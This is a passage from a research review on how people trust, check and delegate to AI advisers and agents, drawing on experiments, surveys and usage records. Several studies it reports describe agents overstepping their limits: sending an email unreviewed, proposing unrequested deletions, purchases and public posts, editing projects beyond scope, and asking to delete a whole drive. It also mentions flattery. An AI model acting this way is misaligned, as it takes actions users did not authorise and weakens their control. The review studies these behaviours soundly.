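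The participants checked more but kept their estimate of the aid the same, as calibrated users should when only the loss grows. The result is cleaner than Johnson's because the participants reported feeling the difference in risk. But the aids never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether the extra checks would have caught one.

### Small rewards and penalties

Experiments with AI advice usually raise the stakes with modest amounts of money or points. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six obscure questions about films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and chose an AI model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In three of their five experiments, with about 2,500 participants in total, they varied both access to the AI and the stakes. When there were stakes,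 a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing.

The stakes reduced reliance on the AI. In the second of these three experiments, which reminded people of the payments at every question, the stakes lowered the number of questions on which people asked for the AI's advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, on average. The share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions people declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%. In the third experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the stakes still raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%.

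Higher stakes didn't raise accuracy in these two experiments when people worked without AI. This suggests that the improvement came from following wrong advice less often, rather than from a general increase in effort.

People still relied on the AI far too much. In the second experiment, when there were stakes, people with the AI answered 16% of questions correctly, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. They lost an average of 6 cents per question, while those without it lost half a cent because they declined to answer 41% of the time. Shaw and Nave, whose experiments Marcoccia and colleagues describe, also found that incentives did not eliminate the harm from consulting an AI that made mistakes.

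With equal rewards and penalties, answering is worthwhile if you are more than 50% sure. In the first of the three experiments, people who had access to the AI and faced stakes were 73.5% confident on average, so answering was reasonable given what they believed. Their mistake was being so confident, and the stakes barely affected that. Average confidence without stakes was 75.9%, which was not significantly different. Raising the penalty encourages people to act on their doubts, but it doesn't help much if using the AI has already removed those doubts.

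Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, found no significant effect of stakes on trust or reliance. They had 360 people classify 20 mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Participants could classify each mushroom themselves or delegate the decision to an AI without seeing its answer. A correct answer earned 15 points, and a wrong one lost 10 points in the low-risk group and 25 in the high-risk group. Overall, participants delegated 35% of the decisions.

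It might seem that a larger penalty should make people more cautious about delegating. But the penalty was the same whoever made the mistake. If the AI is right with probability p and the user with probability u, delegating improves the user's average score by

(p − u)(reward + penalty).

The AI was right on 80% of the mushrooms, while people were right on about 55% of those they classified themselves. If these rates were typical, delegating gained people about 6.2 points per mushroom with the small penalty and 9.9 with the large one, which applied to the high-risk group. Both groups should have delegated but under-relied on the AI, so the null result isn't a sign of good judgement.

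High stakes slightly lowered trust in an experiment on financial advice. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, had 285 people judge advice written in the style of an AI, a financial planner or an online community. The eight scenarios varied in their stakes, their uncertainty and how easily someone could verify the advice. High stakes raised concern that the advice was harmful or misleading by 0.44 standard deviations, lowered trust by 0.11 and lowered willingness to follow the advice by 0.16.

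However, each combination of stakes, uncertainty and verifiability had only one scenario, so the high-stakes advice was about different decisions from the low-stakes advice. People also rated the high-stakes advice as less clear and less suited to the situation. They may have trusted it slightly less because it seemed worse, rather than because more money was involved.

### Loss or evidence of failure

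The results may conflict because the swerves made drivers think the car might fail, which lowered their trust, whereas Johnson's participants had no new reason to doubt the AI. If so, a larger possible loss should affect how carefully people check, but only evidence of unreliability should lower trust.

A smaller driving experiment by Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues (2021), reported in *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behavior*, supports this. It varied the car's reliability and the visibility separately for 37 drivers. Low reliability reduced trust, but low visibility did not. This suggests the swerves mattered more than the rain in the study by Ebinger and colleagues. In general, drivers with more trust in the car watched it less, but this relationship was weaker in poor visibility. So visibility could affect monitoring without changing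 average trust.

Poor visibility makes an accident more likely but not more expensive, so this experiment separates danger outside the car from unreliability without testing the effect of money. Hoesterey and Onnasch's experiment partly fills that gap, since a higher fall made people check more without trusting the aid less. The drives with strong swerves also fit the explanation, because trust fell when there was evidence of failure and no increase in the stakes. The truck is at least consistent with it, because the danger came from outside the car.

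| Experiment | What changed | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoesterey and Onnasch | Height of the fall | No significant change | More checking of exact diagnoses |
| Johnson | Bonus and severity of the disease | No significant change | More over-reliance |
| Abbaspour Onari and colleagues | Penalty for mistakes | No significant change | No significant change |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Payment for accuracy | Not measured | Fewer requests for advice |
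| Kapadia and colleagues | Stakes of the scenario | Slightly lower | Slightly less intended reliance |
| Azevedo-Sa and colleagues | Reliability of the car | Lower when unreliable | Not directly comparable |
| Ebinger and colleagues | Rain, pay and swerves together | Much lower | More monitoring and takeovers |

The explanation fits the trust result from the financial advice experiment least well, although that effect was small and the scenarios differed in other ways. It also doesn't account for Johnson's result on reliance. A larger loss is a reason to check advice more carefully, but it doesn't make wrong advice more believable. As in the mushroom task, Johnson's participants had to give an answer, and the penalty was the same whether the mistake was their own or the AI's. Caution therefore gave them no particular reason to reject the advice. They could take longer, but that didn't necessarily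 help them find the right diagnosis. In the film experiments, by contrast, people could decline to answer without penalty.

Whether participants experienced both levels of risk or only one doesn't explain the conflicting results. Drivers experienced both, while each of Johnson's participants experienced only one, which might have made the difference in risk less obvious to them. But Hoesterey and Onnasch's participants also experienced both, and their trust didn't fall.

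Other studies give mixed results on reliance. Ebinger and colleagues cite one in which people relied less on automated suggestions when mistakes had worse consequences, and another in which riskier situations did not reduce reliance on navigation advice. Fike, Wang and Bashir, in their review *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, found that drops in reported trust did not consistently lead to matching changes in reliance, and that few studies measured what people did after a system's performance got worse.

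### An experiment that would decide

The explanation could be tested in the driving simulator by varying the money and the swerves separately. Each participant would do four drives in the same weather, in a random order, and learn that the car's software was the same throughout. They would really lose either 50p or £5 if the car left its lane and they failed to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that swerves raise the chance of this from 1% to 4% for a driver who isn't watching. The explanation then makes these predictions:

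| Drive | Average loss if unwatched | Trust | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swerves, 50p | 0.5p | High | Low |
| No swerves, £5 | 5p | Equally high | Higher |
| Swerves, 50p | 2p | Lower | Higher |
| Swerves, £5 | 20p | Equally low | Highest |

If trust fell between the first two drives, the size of the loss would be affecting trust directly. If trust fell only with the swerves, the explanation would be right about trust. Monitoring should respond to both the size of the loss and the swerves. The swerves should increase monitoring more when £5 is at stake, because they then add 15p to the average loss, compared with 1.5p at the lower stake.

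Researchers should take the first trust ratings before any swerve. They would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in trust of 0.2 standard deviations. They should also decide in advance how small a difference would count as no change, since the explanation predicts that the money has no effect on trust.

A second version could use Johnson's X-rays to find out why higher stakes increased over-reliance. Half the participants would get a tool that measures the symptoms, so that extra time could lead them to the right diagnosis. If higher stakes increased over-reliance only among people without the tool, the cause would be the lack of a good way to check the AI's advice. If over-reliance increased in both groups, people under pressure may be deferring to the AI even when they could check its advice.

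## Studies of people delegating actions to agents

A larger penalty or a higher ramp makes a mistake more serious. Everyday actions also differ in whether the user can undo them and who else sees them. A user can discard a bad schedule but can't take back a bad email that someone has already received. Two studies from 2026 examined whether people hold back from letting an agent take actions like these, and their results seem at first to conflict.

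### An email sent without asking

Pochampally and colleagues gave 20 computer science undergraduates five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages from the user's computer. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents, and none had used OpenClaw. They did the tasks in a fixed order, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including how well the task had gone, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

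| Task | Stakes, as labelled | Reversible, as labelled | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

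The students trusted the agent least on the email task, and significantly less than on every other task except the schedule. They also wanted to approve the agent's action far more on this task than on any other, and each of these differences was significant. Their ratings for wanting approval averaged 4.65, with a standard deviation of 0.81, which implies that 16 of the 20 students chose the highest possible rating. In their comments, all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview.

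Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when a user is unhappy because the agent did something they would not have authorised, rather than because it made a mistake. They based the idea on comments from students who thought the result was good but were uneasy that the agent had acted alone. They also saw it in the schedule task, where eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file to their folder.

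The email is an awkward example of an unauthorised action, because the task was to draft and send it. One student admitted having told the agent to send the email, but still expected a chance to review it because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". This student was concerned about the email's content as well as about who had the final say. The researchers also asked students how much they wanted to check the result themselves, and the answers did not differ significantly between tasks. This somewhat supports the researchers' view that the students wanted control over the sending and not just a better email, although someone who is asked for approval can both control the sending and improve the email.

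### Irreversibility, visibility and stakes

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the combination of irreversibility and visibility to other people lowered trust, rather than high stakes alone. Their main evidence is that students rated the submission task much like the low-stakes tasks, even though the researchers had labelled it high-stakes and irreversible.

But the agent only picked out the final version of the assignment and checked for missing materials, and the student could verify this before acting on it. Students may have had little desire to approve its actions first because advice leaves nothing to approve. We can infer little from this about how they would have felt if the agent had submitted the assignment. The researchers acknowledge that the email and submission tasks differ in several ways and that their design therefore can't isolate the cause.

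The email task also had the lowest success rating, so students may have trusted the agent less at least partly because it wrote a mediocre email. However, they trusted the agent about equally on the schedule and the submission check, even though the schedule's success rating was half a point lower. The email's quality is a weaker explanation for why students wanted the agent to ask for approval. Success ratings for the email varied widely, while 16 of 20 students gave the top rating for approval, so some students who wanted to be asked must have thought the email was good.

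The fixed task order adds to the uncertainty, because the email task came second and was the first in which the agent did something students couldn't undo. The version of OpenClaw in the study also sent emails without showing them to students first, so the ratings partly reflect that design.

It is also misleading to treat irreversibility as an alternative to stakes, because being able to undo a mistake reduces the loss it causes. Suppose a wrong message does $100 of damage if it stands. If the user notices nine in ten wrong messages in time and undoing one takes $5 worth of trouble, the average damage per wrong message is

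0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $5 = $14.50.

If the user can't undo it, the average damage is $100, about seven times as much. Visibility to others can also increase the damage, both because the user can't make someone unread an email and because the user may be embarrassed. The students may have been responding to stakes after all, if the agent's action in the email task could do more lasting harm than its advice about the assignment.

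### Actions nobody asked for

A later experiment comes closer to separating irreversibility from visibility, because it recorded decisions about individual actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In two of the three groups, with 78 people in total, everyone had to allow or deny all seven. These are the combined results for those two groups:

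| Action nobody had requested | People who allowed it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 67 of 78 (86%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 34 of 78 (44%) |
| Read private messages | 31 of 78 (40%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 30 of 78 (38%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 28 of 78 (36%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 28 of 78 (36%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20 of 78 (26%) |

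Irreversibility alone doesn't explain these choices. People allowed the permanent deletion as often as the lounge pass, and nearly as often as the assistant reading their bank transactions. Visibility explains the choices slightly better, because people allowed the public post least often. But a phone call to the airport also involves an outsider and can't be undone, and most people allowed it, presumably because it seemed useful and harmless. The likely loss could explain the order just as well as visibility. An old timesheet may be worth nothing, while a public post about a trip lets strangers know that the user's home might be empty. The post and the deletion are only eight approvals apart, and each action appeared once, so their order is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

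The difference between requested and unrequested actions is clearer. In the group that had to approve everything, people allowed 94% of the actions that the day's goals required, including spending money, sending messages and deleting things, but 40% of the unrequested ones. So people seem to object more to actions they didn't ask for than to irreversibility itself, which fits the idea behind delegation regret. However, nothing real was at stake, and people may also have allowed the required actions more often because they seemed more useful.

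In other settings, people do mention reversibility and visibility when they explain their choices. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could undo an agent's action. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a user who rarely interfered with her AI companion stepped in when it disclosed her occupation in a public forum.

People may also react less strongly once they are used to agents. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gave 73 frequent users five descriptions each, drawn from 23 kinds of failure that included taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking. Across all 23 kinds, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who had not but thought it could happen. They were also more willing to keep delegating. This may be because the failures turned out to be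 manageable, or because people who had suffered serious ones had stopped using agents and so weren't in the sample. Either way, the reactions of 20 newcomers to OpenClaw may not be typical of regular users.

Mittal and colleagues also found that people expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). In this sense, an action is less worrying when the user can see it, but it can be more worrying when other people can. A professor who replies to a confusing email at least alerts the user to the problem.

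### Deleting records through a chat assistant

The second of the two studies that seem to disagree recorded what people did when they could either use an agent or do the work themselves. Dizon and colleagues had 73 undergraduates do 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts, users and their permissions. Six tasks involved reading records, four creating them, three updating them and three deleting them. Twenty-three students had only the ordinary interface. Another 25 also had a chat assistant that could carry out the tasks, and the other 25 had the same assistant and were told to rely on it as much as possible.

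The researchers treated the operations as a scale of risk, from reading to deleting, and expected people to use the assistant less for the more destructive ones. They counted the messages each person exchanged with the assistant during each task:

| Operation | Average chat interactions per task |
|---|---|
| Read | 0.391 |
| Create | 0.354 |
| Update | 0.250 |
| Delete | 0.386 |

People used the assistant about as much for deleting as for reading. The differences between operations were not statistically significant (p = 0.086), and use was lowest for updating, so even a larger study with the same pattern would not show use falling steadily as operations became more destructive. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use, and this share stayed the same when the researchers controlled for whether a person was instructed to rely on the assistant. Among people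 who were given that instruction, some used it on many tasks and others rarely or never.

The assistant reduced the number of clicks per task but did not significantly change how long tasks took. Tasks took an average of 48 seconds in the group without the assistant, 52 seconds in the group that could choose whether to use it and 47 seconds in the group instructed to rely on it. Clicks per task fell from 10.0 without the assistant to 8.1 with a free choice and 5.7 with the instruction.

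Dizon and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive, rather than as evidence that people ignore risk, because the number of chat interactions is a coarse measure. They note that people might handle a risky task by using the assistant more carefully instead of less often, for example by naming the exact record to delete, and the count would not show this. The count also increases when a task is hard to explain, even if people are no more willing to delegate it, because correcting the assistant takes extra messages. Every participant did the tasks in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected some operations more than others.

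### Wanting approval without refusing to delegate

The OpenClaw students wanted much more control over an irreversible action, while the students managing records showed no sign of avoiding one. Both results can be right because the studies measured different responses. The OpenClaw students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first. They couldn't choose to write the email themselves, so the study can't show whether they would have. Dizon and colleagues recorded whether people used the assistant but didn't ask whether they wanted to approve its actions.

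The delegation model from earlier predicts that these two responses will begin at different levels of loss. In its worked example, checking became worthwhile at a loss of about 11, but doing the task by hand became best only above 280. If a wrong email or deletion causes a loss of 100, a sensible user will still delegate the task but will want to check the action first. Asking people whether they want to approve actions can detect the change at 11, while counting how often they use the assistant can only detect the change at 280.

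The consequences also differed. The records were test data, so deleting a made-up user harmed nobody. The email went to a test account, so it had no real consequences either, but the students could easily imagine a professor reading it. The researchers expect real emails to provoke a stronger reaction. The participants managing records had also heard that the assistant could do the tasks, and after each successful change the application took them to a page showing the result.

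Another difference is how much the agent has to decide for itself. Once a user has named a record, there is only one correct way to delete it. An email to a professor can be too blunt, too long or missing something, and the user may not know what they want it to say until they see a draft. This would explain why a student could ask for the email to be sent and still object to not seeing it first. Neither study tested this, but researchers could compare an email that the user dictates word for word with one that the agent composes.

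### Before and after seeing the answer

The OpenClaw students had to delegate the email before seeing it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) recorded how people delegate before seeing an AI's work and how the same people judge it afterwards. Gor, Sung and colleagues ran 24 quiz matches between teams drawn from 23 experienced trivia players. Before each round, every team picked two teammates from a pool of 16 AI agents, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

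In one type of question, any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points, while an incorrect interruption lost the team 5 and shut it out of the question. A team that didn't trust an AI's judgement could mute it for the rest of the game. The players made 387 delegation decisions this way, without knowing what the AI would say. In the other type, the team agreed on its own answer, then saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation before settling on a joint answer. Teams made 1,440 decisions this way about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

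Players delegated fairly well. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and these eight achieved 79% of the gain possible for a team that knew in advance what every AI would do. Of the muting decisions, 9% came at the best possible moment, 73% came too late, when the AI may already have lost points, and 18% came too early, by an average of about ten questions in a game of 20. Perfect foresight is a harsh standard, since a team often finds out that an AI is unreliable only by letting it make mistakes. The AIs were also active by default, which makes late muting more likely.

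Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team left an AI on, and teams muted more on topics where the AIs did worse, such as music. So players held back mainly because of how the AI was performing. Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues also chose before seeing the AI's answer, and they weighed the AI's performance against their own ability. The researchers estimated that believing the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while being 10 points more confident in themselves lowered the odds by about 14%. Both studies used a fixed penalty for mistakes, so they don't show how stakes affect these decisions.

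Players did very well once they could see the answers:

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| The human team alone | 42.8% |
| One of its AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever of its AIs was right, if either was | 77.6% |
| The team after seeing the AIs' answers | 81.7% |

Teams rarely gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one (1.7%) or failed to adopt an AI's correct answer when their own was wrong (3.9%). Gor and colleagues report slightly different figures in the conference version (1.5% and 3.7%) but reach the same conclusion. The teams' main weakness was that when one AI repeated their own wrong answer, they failed to switch to the other AI's correct answer about 60% to 65% of the time. The confidence scores helped little, and decisions based on them were right only 52% of the time.

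The benefit of seeing an agent's work before it takes effect may not extend to every task. Trivia players can often recognise an answer that they couldn't recall, which makes checking unusually easy. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* also saw the agent's plans in advance, but they trusted the faulty ones about as often as the correct ones. A draft email is probably easy to check too, since the sender can tell whether it says what they meant, but a payment drawn on the wrong account is harder to catch, as the faulty plans were.

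### Expertise and trust in professional work

Checking is harder still when the agent does work that the user couldn't have done alone. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent for 30 minutes. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. Everyone had to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left.

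The task contained a realistic trap. Without guidance, the agent made up a rule for who had left, then "predicted" the outcome from the same data it had used in the rule. The resulting model appeared to be more than 90% accurate but gave no information about who would really leave. Of the 15 people who produced a model, 11 had one with this flaw, and none of them noticed it.

The researchers graded how complete and valid each person's work was and how well the person understood it, and rated how much of the decision-making each person had kept. People who delegated more finished more of the task but understood less of what they had made. Keeping control had a rank correlation of −0.59 with completeness and 0.73 with understanding. Two designers finished everything but could answer none of the questions about how their models worked. The time limit must have caused some of this trade-off,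 since the original version of the task, a hiring test, gave candidates several days. According to the abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the results report significant correlations only with completeness and understanding.

People who said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating to it were more confident in their finished work (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the agent (0.53), but their work was not significantly more complete or valid. This pattern would be expected if trust reflected a general attitude to AI more than the agent's performance on the task. However, the sample was small, and the researchers present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

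Participants said they would delegate less mainly when a task was unfamiliar or when they were responsible for the result. A data scientist who normally reads only the agent's summaries said he would start more manually with a dataset he didn't know. A designer said he wouldn't leave the work to the agent if he had to present it to the company's leaders. Irreversibility wasn't an issue because nothing the agent did in the session was hard to undo.

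Unfamiliarity could also lead people to rely on the agent. One designer with little trust in AI said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." She delegated most of the work and ended the session with high mental strain and the lowest possible confidence in the result. A log of her session would show her heavy reliance on the agent but not that she thought it was risky.

People's descriptions of how they delegate also differed from what they did. Before the session, participants rated how involved they usually stay when working with AI, on a five-level scale. Seven of the 12 people with less data-science expertise were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. The average gap across the 12 was 1.08 levels, compared with almost none among the eight experts. The ratings described participants' usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain part of the gap.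 But only four of the 20 participants changed their rating after the session.

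## Surveys, interviews and usage records

Surveys about delegation rely on self-reports, and many respondents have never used an agent for the task in question. Companies that run agents have records of what people do, but an approval in a log doesn't show whether the user trusted the agent, was in a hurry or hadn't read the request.

### Four factors behind delegation

Lubars and Tan explain people's willingness to delegate a task to AI using four factors: motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and trust in the AI. They drew 100 tasks from academic conferences, the media, well-known occupations and everyday life, including diagnosing cancer and reading a child a bedtime story. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and each person rated one task. About five people per task imagined doing it themselves, and about five others imagined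 asking someone else to do it.

Respondents could do the whole task themselves, lead it with the AI's help, let the AI lead and ask them for confirmation, or automate it fully. Most preferred to lead with the AI's help. Full automation was not the average preference for any of the 100 tasks.

Trust in the AI's ability had the strongest correlation with the amount of automation people wanted, at 0.52 when they imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined someone else doing it. Belief that the AI would protect their interests came next, at 0.48 and 0.52. The correlations for the three components of risk ranged from −0.11 to −0.14 when people imagined someone else doing the task, and weren't significant after correction for the number of tests.

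Part of trust's lead may come from general enthusiasm for AI. Lubars and Tan couldn't test this because each person rated only one task. People who imagined doing the same task themselves barely agreed on how much of it to automate, scoring 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the most contentious tasks.

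Motivation sometimes seemed to matter more than risk. People wanted less AI involvement in reading bedtime stories (1.8 on the four-point scale) than in scheduling an important business meeting (3.0), even though they rated the meeting as riskier. Each average comes from about five people.

### Preferences across work and everyday life

A newer survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), avoided the problem of asking each person about only one task. Its 289 respondents, all American adults who had used AI before, each rated nine scenarios from a pool of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. For each scenario, they said how much of the task they would want an AI to do, from none (0) to all (4).

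The average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health (1.51). Personal finance was in the middle at 2.07, but opinions on it were divided. People wanted the AI to do everything in 17% of the finance ratings and nothing in 19%. Both shares were among the three highest of the nine areas.

Trust was again the strongest predictor of automation. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 points more automation once the researchers accounted for the other measures. Concern about privacy had almost no relationship with automation (0.003 points), and neither did the task's effect on other people's well-being (−0.019 points).

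These results don't show that people ignore risk. The statistical model adjusts for the area of life, which removes differences between areas such as mental health and travel that probably account for much of the variation in stakes. It also holds trust constant. If worry about privacy makes people trust an agent less, and less trust makes them want less automation, the whole effect will appear in the model as an effect of trust. Respondents also had to suppose that an AI "could do this task for you completely", which may have led them to assume that it would succeed.

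Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps control of the important decisions. One respondent was happy for an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but wanted it to ask before confirming one. Of the written answers, 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, and 26% asked for both. But only 9% explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override what the AI did. The question was about how the AI should perform the task, so some people may have assumed the AI would seek their approval. Still, these answers are weak evidence that most users want to approve actions.

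### Polls about money and unsupervised action

People are more reluctant when polls ask about letting an agent act without approval. The market research firm Conjointly surveyed 1,442 Australian adults in October 2026. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that half of them would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking first. A quarter would let it add items to a shopping list, 17% would let it manage a calendar, 8% would let it book flights or holidays, and 7% would let it make a purchase.

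This order roughly follows the possible loss. Slightly more people would let an agent negotiate a lower bill (19%) than manage a calendar, so the order doesn't just reflect an aversion to anything involving money. Perhaps people thought a failed negotiation would leave them no worse off.

SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software and so benefits from concern about fraud, polled 2,026 American adults. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 68% said they used an agent for a personal task at least once a week, but 50% were uncomfortable with one using their credit card details, even for a purchase they had requested. When asked what would increase their trust, 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes. The *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026) from Consumer Reports, a non-profit consumer group, also found unease, with between 56% and 74% of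 Americans uncomfortable with each of five uses of agents in finance.

The wording of these polls makes a big difference. Conjointly also surveyed 1,385 Americans, and only 32% would consider using a "personal AI agent". That is hard to reconcile with the finding that 68% of Americans use an agent every week, so people probably understood the term differently in the two polls. TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* covers a survey of more than 25,000 consumers by Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services. In the survey, 74% said they would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, but only 9% would already let one complete a transaction. The 74% could include people who have little trust in agents but even less in their best friend's shopping.

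### How practitioners handle approval prompts

People who use agents at work can describe real decisions rather than imagined ones. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, mostly for 30 to 45 minutes. They then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about approval prompts, the requests to allow or refuse an action before an agent takes it.

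Scope strongly influenced these decisions. In the survey, 81% of respondents were more likely to approve a request when the access was clearly limited, and 67% were less likely to approve one that didn't fit the task. But limits on access don't always keep an agent to the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too.

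Practitioners also considered whether they could recover from a mistake. Almost all (98%) were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other permissions, while 69% were less willing to let it delete them and 23% said they never would. One interviewee, whose agent once asked to delete the whole C drive, relied on backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. Two users can therefore reasonably answer the same permission prompt differently if only one has backups.

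Time pressure and fatigue reduced scrutiny. A third of respondents had become less careful about permission prompts over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything". Another had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring".

Users sometimes have good reason to check less. In the delegation model, time is scarcer under a deadline, so a user should check less even though the risk is the same. A long run of harmless requests is also some evidence that the next one will be harmless. In line with this, 32% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. But fatigue is a poor reason to approve a request to delete files, because it has no bearing on which files the agent will delete. The researchers therefore warn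 against software that treats repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants.

These answers are self-reported and not always consistent. 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. The researchers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents.

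### What users remember about failures

Mittal and colleagues studied what users wrote about agents without being prompted by a researcher. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. In the most common type, which made up 15% of the failures, the agent kept running without making progress. Agents went beyond the scope of the task in 7.5% of failures and took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking in 4.2%. They asked for unnecessary confirmation in only 1.2%.

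Users complained more than three times as often about an agent failing to ask when it should have as about an agent asking unnecessarily. This ratio doesn't measure how many more prompts they would welcome, because people are more likely to post on Reddit about a deleted database than about an unnecessary click. The language model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

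The survey of 73 frequent users suggests that memory is a poor guide to how common failures are. Before showing participants any examples, Mittal and colleagues asked them to recall an agent letting them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of delegation, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. When participants later read descriptions of the types, every type had happened to at least one person. How often people recalled a type was unrelated to how many had experienced it (a rank correlation of −0.06). Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Users who judge risk by the failures that come to mind can overlook some of the most common ones.

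People who had experienced a failure were also more likely to rewrite their instructions or check the agent's work, while those who only imagined one were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. One participant discarded everything an agent had done and redid the fix by hand, but called the failure only slightly serious and was still somewhat likely to delegate again. So a poll of people who have never used an agent may overestimate how tightly they would restrict one in practice.

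### Records from a coding agent

The most detailed public records of how people supervise an agent come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), and experienced users in about 9%.

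Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A rough calculation suggests that experienced users may also interrupt more within each mode. It assumes that people interrupt at a fixed rate in each mode, that sessions in both modes have the same number of turns, and that only the share of automatic sessions changes, from 20% to 40%. Under these assumptions, interruptions would rise from 5% to 9% only if people interrupted 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others, which is a very large gap.

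Users who interrupt an agent more often don't necessarily catch more errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The rise in automatic approval could also occur without anyone changing their habits. For example, of 1,000 new users, 200 might always approve everything automatically and 800 might never do so. If 100 of the automatic approvers and 150 of the others are still using the product after 750 sessions, the share of automatic sessions will have doubled from 20% to 40%. People whose agent made a serious mistake in their first week are less likely to reach 750 sessions. Those who continue may also have learned what the agent can handle, and Anthropic notes that some may simply have taken a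 while to change the default setting, which requires approval for every action.

Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to judge 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic describes the vast majority as low-risk, but even a small share can matter when an agent takes many actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent taking 250 actions a day would take two irreversible ones.

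People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

These figures may not apply to other agents or tasks. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo. For privacy reasons, Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand, and some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably tests. Anthropic also sells these agents, so it has an interest in showing that people can safely give them more autonomy.

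### Trust, habit or harmless prompts

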